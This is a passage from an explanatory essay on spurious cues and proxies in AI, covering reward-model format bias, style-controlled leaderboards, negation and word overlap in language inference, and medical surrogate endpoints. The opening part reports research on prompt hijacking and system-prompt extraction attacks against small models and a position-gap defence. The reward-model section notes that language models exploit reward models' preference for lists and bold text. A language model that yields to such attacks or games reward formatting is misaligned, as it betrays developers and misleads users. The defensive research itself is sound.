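| With swapped examples | 72% | 96% | 94% | 94% |

(The attacks come from online games. The hijacking attacks try to force the words "Access Granted", and the others try to extract the system prompt.)

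The model still used a second shortcut, treating text near the beginning as the developer's and the rest as less privileged. When the researchers put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main instruction, accuracy on one simple attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Putting them after the main instruction did much less harm. Meaningless filler had a similar effect, and so did changing only the position numbers that the model receives with each token (a word or piece of a word), so distance from the beginning was itself the cause.

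Wang and colleagues call task type and nearness to the beginning spurious signals, and the tags and the relative order of the two parts invariant ones. The moved-marking test supports them on task type, because an instruction from the developer is still the developer's whether it asks for a grammar check or a poem. Relative order is less clear-cut. It is a reliable guide in this template because the system's part always comes first, but if the developers put the user's text first and moved the tags accordingly, the right answer would follow the tags.

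Their remedy complicates the matter further because it uses position. Strengthening the tags had only limited effects, so the researchers inserted a gap in the position numbers between the system's part and the user's. If the last system token has number k, the first user token gets k + 1 + d, with d set to 256 or 512. With the first training set, resistance to extraction attacks rose from 33% to 62% in Llama and from 70% to 92% in Gemma-2-9b-it, a second model. Resistance to hijacking rose less, from 33% to 37% in Llama and from 37% to 50% in Gemma, and Llama's score on one set of attacks fell from 90% to 85%. Accuracy on ordinary password checks barely changed.

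So position was a shortcut when it meant distance from the beginning, which depends on how much a developer happens to write. It was part of the solution when it meant the gap, which depends only on who wrote what, because the software inserts it exactly where the role changes. By adding the gap, the designers created a second marker with the same meaning as the tags. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them.

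### Lists, bold text and length

Developers own role tags, but it is much less clear who owns the formatting of an answer. A reward model is a network that scores answers, and developers use its scores to train language models. It is usually trained on choices between pairs of answers. If it gives higher scores to lists, language models will learn to write lists.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured such preferences when the field was less familiar with them. For each formatting pattern, they made 200 pairs of answers by taking answers that contained the pattern and removing only that. They reasoned that an unbiased judge should pick the formatted version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked it 89.5% of the time for bold text, 75.75% for lists and 86.75% for emojis. Reward models varied. One, ArmoRM, picked bold text 98% of the time but showed almost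 no preference for lists, at 50.5%.

People share some of GPT-4's preferences. In 49,865 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. The answers also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't show that people voted for the winners because they were longer. GPT-4's preferences were generally stronger than people's, and people didn't share its preference for emojis and links.

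Very little data can create a preference like this. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with the relevant patterns from a training set of 71,600 pairs, and the resulting reward model chose lists 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the list always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the rate rose to 77.5%. Adding the same share of pairs favoring bold text raised the rate at which the model chose bold text from 57.5% to 88%. Language models can then exploit the preference, since adding a list is easier than improving an answer.

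The 50% standard rests on the assumption that formatting adds nothing. Zhang and colleagues allow that some format preferences may be intrinsic to people, and argue that even these can cause trouble when training amplifies them. For some questions the assumption is plainly false. If a user asks for a table, an answer without one is worse. The user has the authority to choose the format, so if they ask for prose instead, prose is the right format. A requested table is part of the goal in the same way as a stop line.

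Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, present a method that can respect this difference. They divide an answer's attributes into causal ones, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, which only correlate with it. If Q is the question, A the answer, C(A) its causal attributes and R* the true reward, they assume

R*(Q, A) = f*(Q, C(A)).

Once the question and the causal attributes are fixed, the spurious attributes make no difference. The paper's introduction gives length and formatting as examples of spurious attributes. But someone has to decide which attributes belong in C, because the equation doesn't specify them.

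In practice, a language model decides which attributes count as causal. It receives a question with two answers and instructions to list five mutually exclusive attributes, with importance scores that add up to 1. When a user requested a table of two possible causes of global warming, the model listed accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1), so format counted as causal. Elsewhere the paper treats a list as spurious, in an answer to a user who had asked for a plumbing diagram described "in natural language". These verdicts are consistent because the two users asked for different things.

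The language model then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse. For the global warming question, it flattened the table into plain text, and the reward model learned to score that version lower. In a second kind of training pair, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie. They say this teaches the reward model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant to the question. The method therefore keeps the preference for formatting but makes it conditional on relevance.

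With Gemma-2-9B-IT as the base, the method scored 87.84% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 82.54% for the best rival method compared. It also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that should not affect an answer's score. These are good results, but they measure agreement with the benchmarks' verdicts, so they can't show that the attributes were the right ones. The training preferences came from GPT-4 and the attributes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, with further language model prompts as a check. No person decided what mattered for each question. A user's request largely determines this when it mentions a format, but most requests don't mention one.

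The attributes also overlap more than the instructions allow. In the global warming example, the model wrote under "format" that consistent formatting promotes clarity, which was supposed to be a separate attribute. Providing a table also appears under completeness. When the model tried to make one answer more concise, it dropped the table's header row, and the automatic check rejected the result. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that changing a causal attribute can also change spurious ones, and vice versa. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) similarly reports that asking a model to be concise makes it seem less expert.

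### Subtracting style

Leaderboards have tried to avoid these judgments by statistically controlling for style. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the organisers of Chatbot Arena asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when many people's experience suggested otherwise. When they adjusted for length and markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text), the ranking changed. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes style control for another leaderboard.

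In simplified form, such a method fits the equation

log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ(s_A − s_B),

where β is a model's strength, s is the amount of some style feature in its answer, and γ is how much that feature sways the votes. The leaderboard then ranks models by β alone, as if their answers had the same style.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies the idea to a benchmark on which a language model judges answers to 805 prompts. Models could raise their scores on the original version by writing more. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the new version predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then uses the prediction to calculate a length-controlled win rate. This change raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.93 to 0.98. The Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its ranking still included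 whatever people like about long answers. The higher correlation therefore suggests that the automatic judge favored length more than people did and that the correction removed much of the excess, not that length is worthless.

There is good evidence that style can inflate ratings. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that those with factual errors could be rated higher than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that language-model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. A judge who prefers a confident, well-formatted wrong answer to a brief correct one has made an error, even if the reader likes the formatting.

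A numbered list helps a reader who is following twelve steps with wet hands, and a table makes it easier to compare five phones. This formatting is part of a good answer even when nobody asked for it. LMSYS makes a similar point about its voters, for whom "it's not just what you say, but how you say it".

The regression can't separate these effects. Suppose people vote for the version with a list 60% of the time when two answers have the same content. The list might help them find what they need, or it might only make the answer look thorough. The votes are the same in both cases, so γ is too (ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41), and subtracting it brings the two versions back to 50%. This discards a real improvement if the list helps readers, and corrects an error if it doesn't. Both effects are probably present, so γ = h + b, where h is help to the reader and b is mere appearance. We can estimate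 only the sum from the votes, and collecting more of them would only make that estimate more precise.

Correcting for style can also remove some of the effect of content. Long answers are often long because they contain more, and a regression that measures length but not content will attribute part of the content's effect to length. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with emotional tone, since its analysis is observational and positive answers may also tend to be better. If the correction uses a single γ for every prompt, it also ignores what users request. When only one model supplies a table the user asked for, the regression discounts that table as much as one nobody wanted.

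## Can a task need a cue that is misleading on its own?

If the warehouse's loading bays are open only where there is both a door and a marking, a robot needs to look for the marking to avoid stopping at closed bays. But if it looks only for the marking, it will stop in the middle of an aisle.

Words are often necessary for a task but misleading on their own. "Not" turns "good" into a complaint and "bad" into faint praise, so a reader who ignores it will misjudge many film reviews, and so will a reader who takes it as a sign of a bad film. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) point out in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that researchers have called such cues spurious, along with cues that have nothing to do with the answer, such as a director's name. Replacing "Spielberg" with another name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" leaves the review positive.

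Their example of a necessary cue comes from natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The premise is that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis, "The differential will not grow", contradicts it. If someone blanks out "not", nobody can tell what the label should be.

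Researchers still had good reason to worry about "not". Crowd workers asked to write a contradiction often just negated the premise, so "not" predicts contradiction in the training data more strongly than it would if they had written more varied sentences. The correlation comes partly from the workers' habits and partly from the word's meaning.

### Necessity and sufficiency

*Probabilities of causation* (Pearl, 1999) formally defines necessary and sufficient causes and argues that necessity and sufficiency are independent aspects of causation. For example, a fire needs both oxygen and a flame, so removing either one prevents it. Striking a match in an ordinary room usually starts a fire because oxygen is already there, but adding oxygen to a room without a flame usually does nothing. Both are necessary, but the match is much closer to sufficient. The word "not" resembles the oxygen because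 it is necessary but far from sufficient on its own.

Joshi and colleagues apply these definitions to text. Let x be the cue, c the rest of the text and y the label. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the label would change if something else stood in the cue's place:

PN(x, y | c) = P(label without x ≠ y | the text has x, context c and label y).

The probability of sufficiency (PS) starts from a text that has neither the cue nor the label, and is the chance that putting the cue in would produce the label:

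PS(x, y | c) = P(label with x = y | the text lacks x, has context c and a label other than y).

Suppose that only "also", "probably", "soon" and "never" could replace "not" in "The differential will not grow", and that all four are equally likely. The first three remove the contradiction and "never" preserves it, so PN is 3/4. "The differential will grow" is not a contradiction, but adding "not" makes it one, so PS in this context is 1.

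That may be surprising for a cue that is supposed to be insufficient, but it depends heavily on the rest of the sentence. For example, if the premise is "A woman is eating lunch" and the hypothesis is "The woman is tired", the label is neutral. It stays neutral if the hypothesis becomes "The woman is not tired", so PS here is 0. If a third of all suitable texts were like the first example and the rest like the second, the average PS would be 1/3. When Joshi and colleagues describe "not" as having high PN and low PS, they mean these averages, both of which are low for the director's name.

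They define a cue's spuriousness as 1 − PS, so any cue that sometimes fails to produce the label is at least somewhat spurious. They admit that this may be too strict, since context can alter the effect of almost anything in language. Under this definition, a cue can also be both spurious and necessary, so a tester can't tell from its spuriousness alone whether the model should use it.

PN and PS depend on what the label would have been if the cue had been different, so they can't be calculated by counting examples in a dataset. Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the cues in a sample of only 20 examples, then labelled the results themselves. They estimated PN at 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for a punctuation mark.

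### What counts as removing the cue?

The figure for word overlap is open to question. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor", which follows from it. They then change one word of the hypothesis at a time. The label becomes neutral when the hypothesis is "The teacher paid the doctor", "The actor liked the doctor" or "The actor paid the guard". Only changing "The actor" to "An actor" leaves the label unchanged.

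But the three edits that change the label also change what happened. "The performer compensated the physician" shares almost no words with the premise but still follows from it. Entailment seems to require the right meaning rather than the word overlap that often accompanies it.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) takes this view and calls both overlap and negation "logically independent" of the inference relation. Ravuru and Srivastava used one language model to rewrite texts so that a cue was removed but the label was preserved, and another to check the result. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the right label. Removing overlap lowered the predicted probability of entailment by 11 to 15 percentage points on average, and removing negation words lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by about 8 points. These changes are errors because the right answer stayed the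 same.

The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because they make different edits. Deleting "not" from "will not grow" changes the meaning, so a good model should change its answer. Rewriting the phrase as "will stay the same" removes the negation word but preserves the contradiction, so a good model should keep its answer. "Not" is necessary to the sentence as written, though other wordings can express the same meaning.

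### Two challenge sets that disagree

Joshi and colleagues trained two language models, BERT-base and RoBERTa-large, on MNLI, a large collection of inference pairs. A model can do well on MNLI partly by guessing "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats the premise's words. They tested for this on HANS, a set of high-overlap pairs that other researchers had designed to expose such rules, and on the MNLI validation pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appeared in the premise.

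| Accuracy on high-overlap pairs | HANS: entailment | HANS: non-entailment | MNLI: entailment | MNLI: non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large appears to rely heavily on overlap in HANS but hardly at all in the MNLI pairs. A model that answered "entailment" whenever overlap was high would score 0% on non-entailment pairs in both sets. BERT-base scores close to 0% on those pairs in HANS but 82.5% in MNLI, so it doesn't always follow that rule.

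HANS also requires grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as passives ("The senators were helped by the managers") and adverbs like "probably". A model that fails on these sentences may be relying on overlap, may not have learned how passives work, or may fall back on overlap only when it can't handle the grammar. The MNLI score could be misleading in the other direction, because when a crowd worker makes a contradiction by adding "not" to the premise, the pair has high overlap, but a model can label it correctly by reacting to "not".

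These are old models, but the HANS result persists in some newer ones. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. Both scored between 92% and 94% on ordinary MNLI pairs. On HANS, Llama got 99.9% of the entailment pairs right but only 39.2% of the non-entailment pairs, and Qwen got 99.2% and 45.1%. Their own method, which trains on written descriptions of the right principle and of a misleading one, raised the non-entailment scores only to 47.5% and 50.3%.

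This is weak evidence about the strongest current systems, because both models date from 2024, a small training set probably encourages simple rules, and people usually prompt the strongest systems without any such training. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) does suggest that word overlap still matters for language models more broadly. On inference pairs involving metaphor, models tended to do better when the premise and hypothesis had more similar wording, though this is only a correlation.

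### Balancing the data and erasing the cue

A common remedy for a spurious correlation is to balance the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of this by training RoBERTa-large on one group of examples and testing it on another, with the labels balanced in each. Their irrelevant cue was "!!" added to the end of some hypotheses. A model trained on examples with the exclamation marks did about equally well on examples without them.

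By contrast, a model trained only on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially those labelled entailment, even though overlap didn't predict the label in its training data. This is probably because the two groups require different knowledge. Inferring "It stayed cold for the entire week" from "It stayed cold for the whole week" requires knowledge of synonyms, while inferring that someone who lives in northern Canada stays in a cold place requires some knowledge of geography, which balancing the labels doesn't provide.

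Another remedy is to erase the cue from the model's internal representation of the text. Joshi and colleagues repeatedly found a direction in the representation from which a simple classifier could predict the cue, then removed that direction. After about 300 rounds, this had largely removed overlap, and accuracy on high-overlap non-entailment pairs had fallen sharply. Erasing negation did less damage at first, but accuracy eventually dropped suddenly. Erasing the exclamation marks made little difference. This result is an important control because 300 rounds could remove a good part of a 1,024-dimensional representation and might have damaged the model whatever the cue was.

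The damage also depends on the model. Ravuru and Srivastava used a newer method to erase the cues that their tests had shown BERT and RoBERTa-base, a smaller relative of RoBERTa-large, to use. Both models used overlap and negation. Erasing BERT's nine cues lowered its accuracy on SNLI, a similar collection of pairs, from 80.1% to 62.6%. Erasing RoBERTa-base's six cues lowered its accuracy from 84.3% to 82.3%, so the smaller number of cues may explain part of the difference.

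A drop in performance after a cue is erased does not prove that the task needs the cue. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) gives the example of a CV classifier that can become worse at recognising professions when gender is erased, because some professions are strongly associated with gender. Joshi and colleagues reduced this problem by first making the cue and the label independent in the training data. A more careful erasure method may not help much. Holsteg and colleagues designed one that preserves the representation's covariance with the task label, but they also proved that a retrained, unregularised linear classifier makes the same predictions after any projection that erases the same directions.

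A model that handles a necessary cue properly still represents it. To represent "not good" as a unit, for example, a model has to represent "not" somehow. Joshi and colleagues found that a simple classifier could detect overlap in a model's representation with 90.5% accuracy after ordinary training and 91.5% after training on balanced data. So finding such a cue in a model's representation is poor evidence that the model is using it as a shortcut.

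### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a much simpler standard. In a language understanding task, they argue, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. With two labels, a dataset meets their standard if

P(y | x) = 1/2

for every word x, so that no word gives away the answer by itself. Their example is "amazing", which makes a film review more likely to be positive. A competent reader knows that the word can also appear in negated, sarcastic or metaphorical sentences, and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

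They show that real datasets are bound to fall short. Imagine that someone collects reviews from a perfectly balanced source but throws out a share r of the negative ones that contain "amazing". Among the remaining reviews with the word, the proportion that are positive is 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.1, this is about 52.6%. Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't bring it back to 50%, and it makes the deviation easier to detect. If n is the number of times a word appears and p̂ the observed proportion of positive labels, their test statistic is

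z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n).

A word with p̂ = 0.51 has a z of 0.2 after 100 appearances, which is indistinguishable from chance. After 100,000 appearances, its z is about 6.3, which is very strong evidence of a correlation. A large enough dataset will therefore contain many "spurious" words, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to".

Gardner and colleagues concede that using the word "amazing" helps if the goal is only to classify film reviews accurately. They object to it when the goal is to build, or test for, a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Their standard therefore assumes the second goal, which a company that wants to sort its reviews may not share.

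Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies with a toy grammar. Each sentence is a review made up of a food, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "The pizza isn't disappointing". Half the reviews are positive. The sentiment depends on the verb and the adjective, not the food.

Suppose first that the reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi. A parameter α sets how strongly, so that

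P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α)/2.

If α is 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are positive. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any particular review leaves its sentiment alone. The word is correlated with the label, and the label doesn't depend on it. (Eisenstein calls the label counterfactually invariant to the food.)

Now suppose that each review is equally likely to use a plain verb or a negated one, whatever its sentiment. The possible combinations are then equally common:

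| | "delicious" | "disappointing" |
|---|---|---|
| "is" | positive | negative |
| "isn't" | negative | positive |

Half the reviews with "isn't" are positive, and so are half of those with "delicious". Neither word predicts sentiment by itself, so the dataset passes Gardner and colleagues' test for both. But changing either word in any review reverses its sentiment, so the label depends on both cues even though it correlates with neither.

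The perfect balance in this table is also very unusual. Suppose 5% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones use a negated verb, which is plausible because people seem more inclined to write "isn't delicious" than "isn't disappointing". Then only 20% of the reviews with "isn't" are positive, and about 83% of those with a positive adjective are. This can happen even when the data is collected well. Eisenstein concludes that almost every word will be correlated with the label in practice, and that only knowledge of the subject can identify which correlations threaten a model's reliability. For example, no statistic computed from the reviews reveals that pizza is irrelevant to sentiment.

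Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show that too much balancing can remove the signal a model needs to learn. Their training set consists of "very good" and "not bad", labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", labelled negative. No single word predicts the label, but a model can still memorise the four pairs and then fail on "not very good". Balancing pairs of words too, the natural next step, would leave nothing to learn, because the pairs are the only signal in this set.

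Even Eisenstein's causal analysis doesn't explain why researchers complain about "not" and rarely about "delicious". In the toy grammar, both words affect the sentiment, but neither determines it alone. Eisenstein notes that singling out negation needs further justification, and suggests that perhaps a word should directly inform only a few kinds of label. "Delicious" is specifically about whether something is good, while "not" can appear in a sentence about anything.

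### Testing for use and for over-reliance

If a tester changes a cue and the model's answer changes, the model uses that cue. This is a fault when the cue is a director's name, but it is usually correct when the cue is "not", and in that case the tester should worry if the answer stays the same.

Language models often give the same answer after a question is negated. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?", inserted "not" or another negation, and counted how often a model that had answered the original correctly repeated its answer. Average rates for the eight models ranged from 37% to 71%, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40%. The more confident a model had been in its answer, the more likely it was to repeat it. The wording of a negation can also matter. *Benchmarking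 LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy when the same negation is a prefix and when it is the word "not".

An ordinary shortcut test would reward this failure. If a tester listed "not" as a spurious cue, inserted it, and checked that the answer stayed the same, the models that ignored "not" most often would score highest.

Over-reliance requires a different test, in which the tester keeps the cue and changes something else so that the right answer changes:

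| Test | Correct result for an irrelevant cue | Correct result for a necessary cue |
|---|---|---|
| Change the cue, keep the rest | The answer stays the same | The answer usually changes |
| Keep the cue, change the rest so that the label changes | The answer changes | The answer changes |

Some methods for explaining a model's decisions score the two properties separately. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) describes one that measures sufficiency by holding a feature at its original value, letting all the others vary, and checking how much harder it becomes to find a version of the input that changes the output. If it becomes much harder, the feature nearly determines the output by itself. This measures whether the feature is sufficient for the model, but someone still has to decide whether it should be.

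The second test is harder to interpret, because the tester cannot change the label without changing something besides the cue. To make a "not good" review positive while keeping "not", the tester has to replace "good" with "bad" or something similar, and the model then has to interpret the new combination correctly. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the result depends on the new features as well as on the cue, which is how one model can get such different results on HANS and MNLI.

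Ravuru and Srivastava start with existing pairs in which the cue is present but the label isn't the one it suggests, such as a hypothesis that contains "not" but isn't labeled a contradiction. They check whether the model predicts "contradiction" more often on these pairs than when the cue is absent. Because the pairs may also differ in other ways, the researchers then use the rewrites that remove the cue and preserve the label. But they acknowledge that a rewrite can't hold every other property of a text fixed.

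A tester would face the same difficulty in the warehouse. Suppose the robot should stop only where there is both a door and a marking. If the tester paints over the marking and the robot drives past, this shows that the robot uses the marking, as it should. To find out whether it relies on the marking too much, the tester has to leave the marking and remove the door, perhaps by bricking it up. If the robot still stops, it may be ignoring doors, or it may have mistaken the bricked-up doorway for a door because it had never seen a doorway bricked up.

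## When is a proxy good enough to rely on?

Suppose the warehouse company finally decides that the robot should stop at doors. The yellow marking is then a proxy, a cue that is not the goal but that the robot can use as evidence of it. If markings defined the bays, a robot that followed them would be right by definition. A robot that follows a proxy is right only as often as the proxy is, and someone has to judge whether that is often enough. It is reasonable to rely on a proxy if:

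- it gives information that the system's other cues don't already give;
- its relation to the goal holds in all the places where the system will work;
- the people affected can tolerate the errors it causes;
- nobody has a reason to manipulate it;
- someone would notice if it stopped working.

A proxy can be weak on one of these and still be usable. For example, a company can accept some risk that the paint will wear off if it would find out within a day.

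### Following the paint

Suppose half the spots where the robot might stop have doors. There are markings at 98% of the doors and at 4% of the other spots. The robot also has a camera that tries to recognise doors directly. It is right 90% of the time, both at doors and elsewhere, and its mistakes are independent of the markings. A robot that follows the markings alone misses 2% of doors and stops wrongly at 4% of other spots, so its error rate is

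0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.03.

The camera alone has an error rate of 10%. To see whether the robot should combine the camera with the marking, we can use Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a door by how many times more likely each observation is at a door than elsewhere. The odds start at 1 to 1. A marking multiplies them by 0.98/0.04, or 24.5, and the absence of one divides them by 0.96/0.02, or 48. The camera multiplies them by 9 if it detects a door and divides them by 9 if it doesn't.

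| Marking | Camera | Odds of a door | Probability of a door | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Door | 220.5 to 1 | 99.5% | stop |
| Yes | No door | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | stop |
| No | Door | 1 to 5.3 | 16% | drive on |
| No | No door | 1 to 432 | 0.2% | drive on |

The best decision follows the marking in every row. The camera is meant to detect what the company cares about, but its reading never changes what the robot should do. The robot would fail every case in a shortcut test made up of unmarked doors and stray markings, even though no rule based on these two cues makes fewer mistakes in the warehouse than following the marking.

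*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) uses a fairer standard for such a case. It compares how much a network relies on each feature with how much the statistically optimal classifier would, and treats the difference as shortcut bias. By that standard the robot has no bias, but the deep networks in the study did, because they favoured features that were easy to extract, sometimes over features that predicted better. A robot might therefore follow bright paint just because it is bright, even in a warehouse where the camera was the better guide.

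Refusing to use a proxy can also make a system less accurate. If the company painted over every marking, the robot's error rate would rise from 3% to 10%. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) proved for a simple type of linear model that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy, even when the feature is equally common with every label. Removing it can also make the model more susceptible to other spurious features. They found similar effects in more complex models that detected toxic comments or classified photographs of faces.

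The table assumes that missing a door and stopping at a spot without one are equally bad. If a needless stop were more than 2.7 times as bad, the robot should drive past a marking where the camera detects no door. If a missed door were more than 5.3 times as bad, the robot should stop at an unmarked spot where the camera detects one. So whether the camera is useful depends partly on how bad each mistake is for the company.

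### Worn paint

At some of the company's other sites, the paint has worn off and only half the doors still have markings. Stray markings are as common as before. A robot that follows the markings there has an error rate of

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.27.

Suppose a share w of sites have worn paint and every site has the same number of spots. Following the markings alone then gives an average error rate of 0.03(1 − w) + 0.27w, which stays below the camera's 10% until w reaches about 0.29. A robot that can use both cues should change its rule sooner. If it stops wherever it sees a marking or the camera detects a door, its error rate is 6.9% at freshly painted sites and 9.3% at worn ones. On average, this is lower than the error rate from markings alone once more than about 18% of sites are worn.

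The average error rate can be low even if the robot does badly at some sites. If a tenth of the sites are worn, the average error rate is 5.4%, well below the camera's. But at each worn site the robot drives past half the doors, the same ones every day, and the staff there gain nothing from its accuracy elsewhere. If one of those sites ships medicines, the company might reasonably choose the camera there, or at every site if it has to use one rule, despite the camera's higher average error.

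Pooling groups can even create a correlation that exists within none of them. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone*, asks when a company can release changes to a language-model product based on good automated test scores, without first trying the changes on users. He constructs two classes of changes. Within each class, the effect on the test score is uncorrelated with the effect on users, but when he pools the classes, the squared correlation is 0.81. This can happen if one class tends to have larger effects on both the score and users. Similarly, in the pneumonia study, the hospital was a useful cue only when the scans were pooled.

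The paint at the worn sites is a different case, because it is still informative. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on predicting which algorithm will solve a problem best, defines a spurious feature as one that adds information to the core feature in training but adds none in deployment. By that definition the marking isn't spurious even where the paint is worn, because a door there is still 12.5 times as likely to have a marking as another spot is. What has changed is the meaning of a missing marking. At a freshly painted site, only 2% of unmarked spots are doors, while at a worn site 34% are. The robot fails because it treats both sites alike. (Some learning methods try to keep unstable cues of this kind and adjust how the system uses them.)

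The robot is also unlikely to discover its mistake, because it drives past unmarked doors without stopping and has no record that they were there. Schultzberg describes the same problem for software. Once a company releases high-scoring changes without an experiment, it no longer measures how those changes affect users, so the test could stop predicting anything and the remaining experiments might not reveal it. He recommends running experiments on a random sample of the changes that the company would otherwise release without one. In the warehouse, someone could inspect a random sample of unmarked spots.

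The camera can help here too, although it is too unreliable to overrule the markings at any single spot on a freshly painted site. Across 200 spots, it should report a door where there is no marking about 11 times if the paint is fresh and about 55 times if it is worn. A supervisor who saw the higher number would know that something had changed.

### Surrogates in medicine

Medical researchers have long argued about when to trust a proxy. Deaths and heart attacks can take years to count, so a trial may instead measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) sets the strictest formal standard: a valid test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome that matters to patients.

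To make this checkable, he proposed that once we know a patient's surrogate history, the treatment should tell us nothing more about the outcome. Let λ be the rate at which the outcome (death, say) occurs at time t among patients who have not yet had it, S the history of the surrogate up to then, and x the treatment. The criterion is

λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S).

The surrogate must also predict the outcome. The equation excludes any effect of the treatment that bypasses the surrogate. For example, tumour shrinkage is not a valid surrogate for survival if one of the drugs has life-threatening side effects, because two patients whose tumours shrank equally would face different risks of dying depending on which drug they took.

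A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular treatments. Prentice thought blood pressure might serve as a surrogate in comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not in comparing cholesterol drugs. He also showed how demanding the criterion is, using the example of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in screening trials. "Advanced" has to be defined broadly enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying of the disease, but narrowly enough that screening makes no further difference to the risk among women with the diagnosis.

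The floor marking fails the same kind of test if we substitute the site for the treatment. The probability that an unmarked spot has a door still depends heavily on the site. It is 2% at one kind of site and 34% at the other.

The criterion can fail even when a treatment works only through the surrogate. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work*, gives a small example. Let T be the treatment (1 or 0) and U a hidden factor, such as general health, that is independent of it. The surrogate is S = T + U and the outcome is Y = S + U. The treatment affects Y only by raising S. But since U = S − T, the expected outcome is

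E[Y | S, T] = 2S − T,

which still depends on T. If two patients have the same S and only one received the treatment, the untreated patient must have had better health to begin with.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates. He cited a large heart disease trial in which the treated group's blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol improved, but the expected difference in deaths did not appear. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials*, a recent review, calls his definition scientifically sound but impractical for most trials. In practice, medicine recognises degrees of support for a surrogate. According to *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration distinguishes candidate, reasonably likely and fully validated surrogates.

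Another approach is to check across many completed trials whether treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) cites blood pressure as a surrogate that researchers have validated for blood pressure drugs. Tumour shrinkage was a weaker surrogate for checkpoint inhibitors, a type of cancer drug that works through the immune system. Patients whose tumours shrink do live longer, but across 24 trials the correlation between a drug's effect on shrinkage and its effect on survival was only 0.57, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.89.

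Schultzberg proves that this kind of validity and Prentice's are logically independent. A surrogate could meet Prentice's criterion within every trial and still be useless for predicting the result of the next one, for instance if raising it helped patients in some trials and harmed them in others. A proxy's record across earlier cases seems more useful than Prentice's criterion for deciding whether to rely on it in a new case, if the new case resembles the earlier ones.

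That evidence can be hard to get, and a proxy's failure isn't always obvious. Chen analysed a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, using early signals to estimate the effect on later purchases. The estimate was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer only 7.2% of the time. A statistical check for this problem flagged it in just 11% of random splits of the data.

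### The CAST trial

Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a risk factor for sudden death. Some drugs suppress these beats, so it was plausible that they would save lives. According to DeMets and colleagues, hundreds of thousands of patients a year received them before anyone had properly tested whether they did. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this, and its *Preliminary report* (1989) appeared four months after Prentice's paper.

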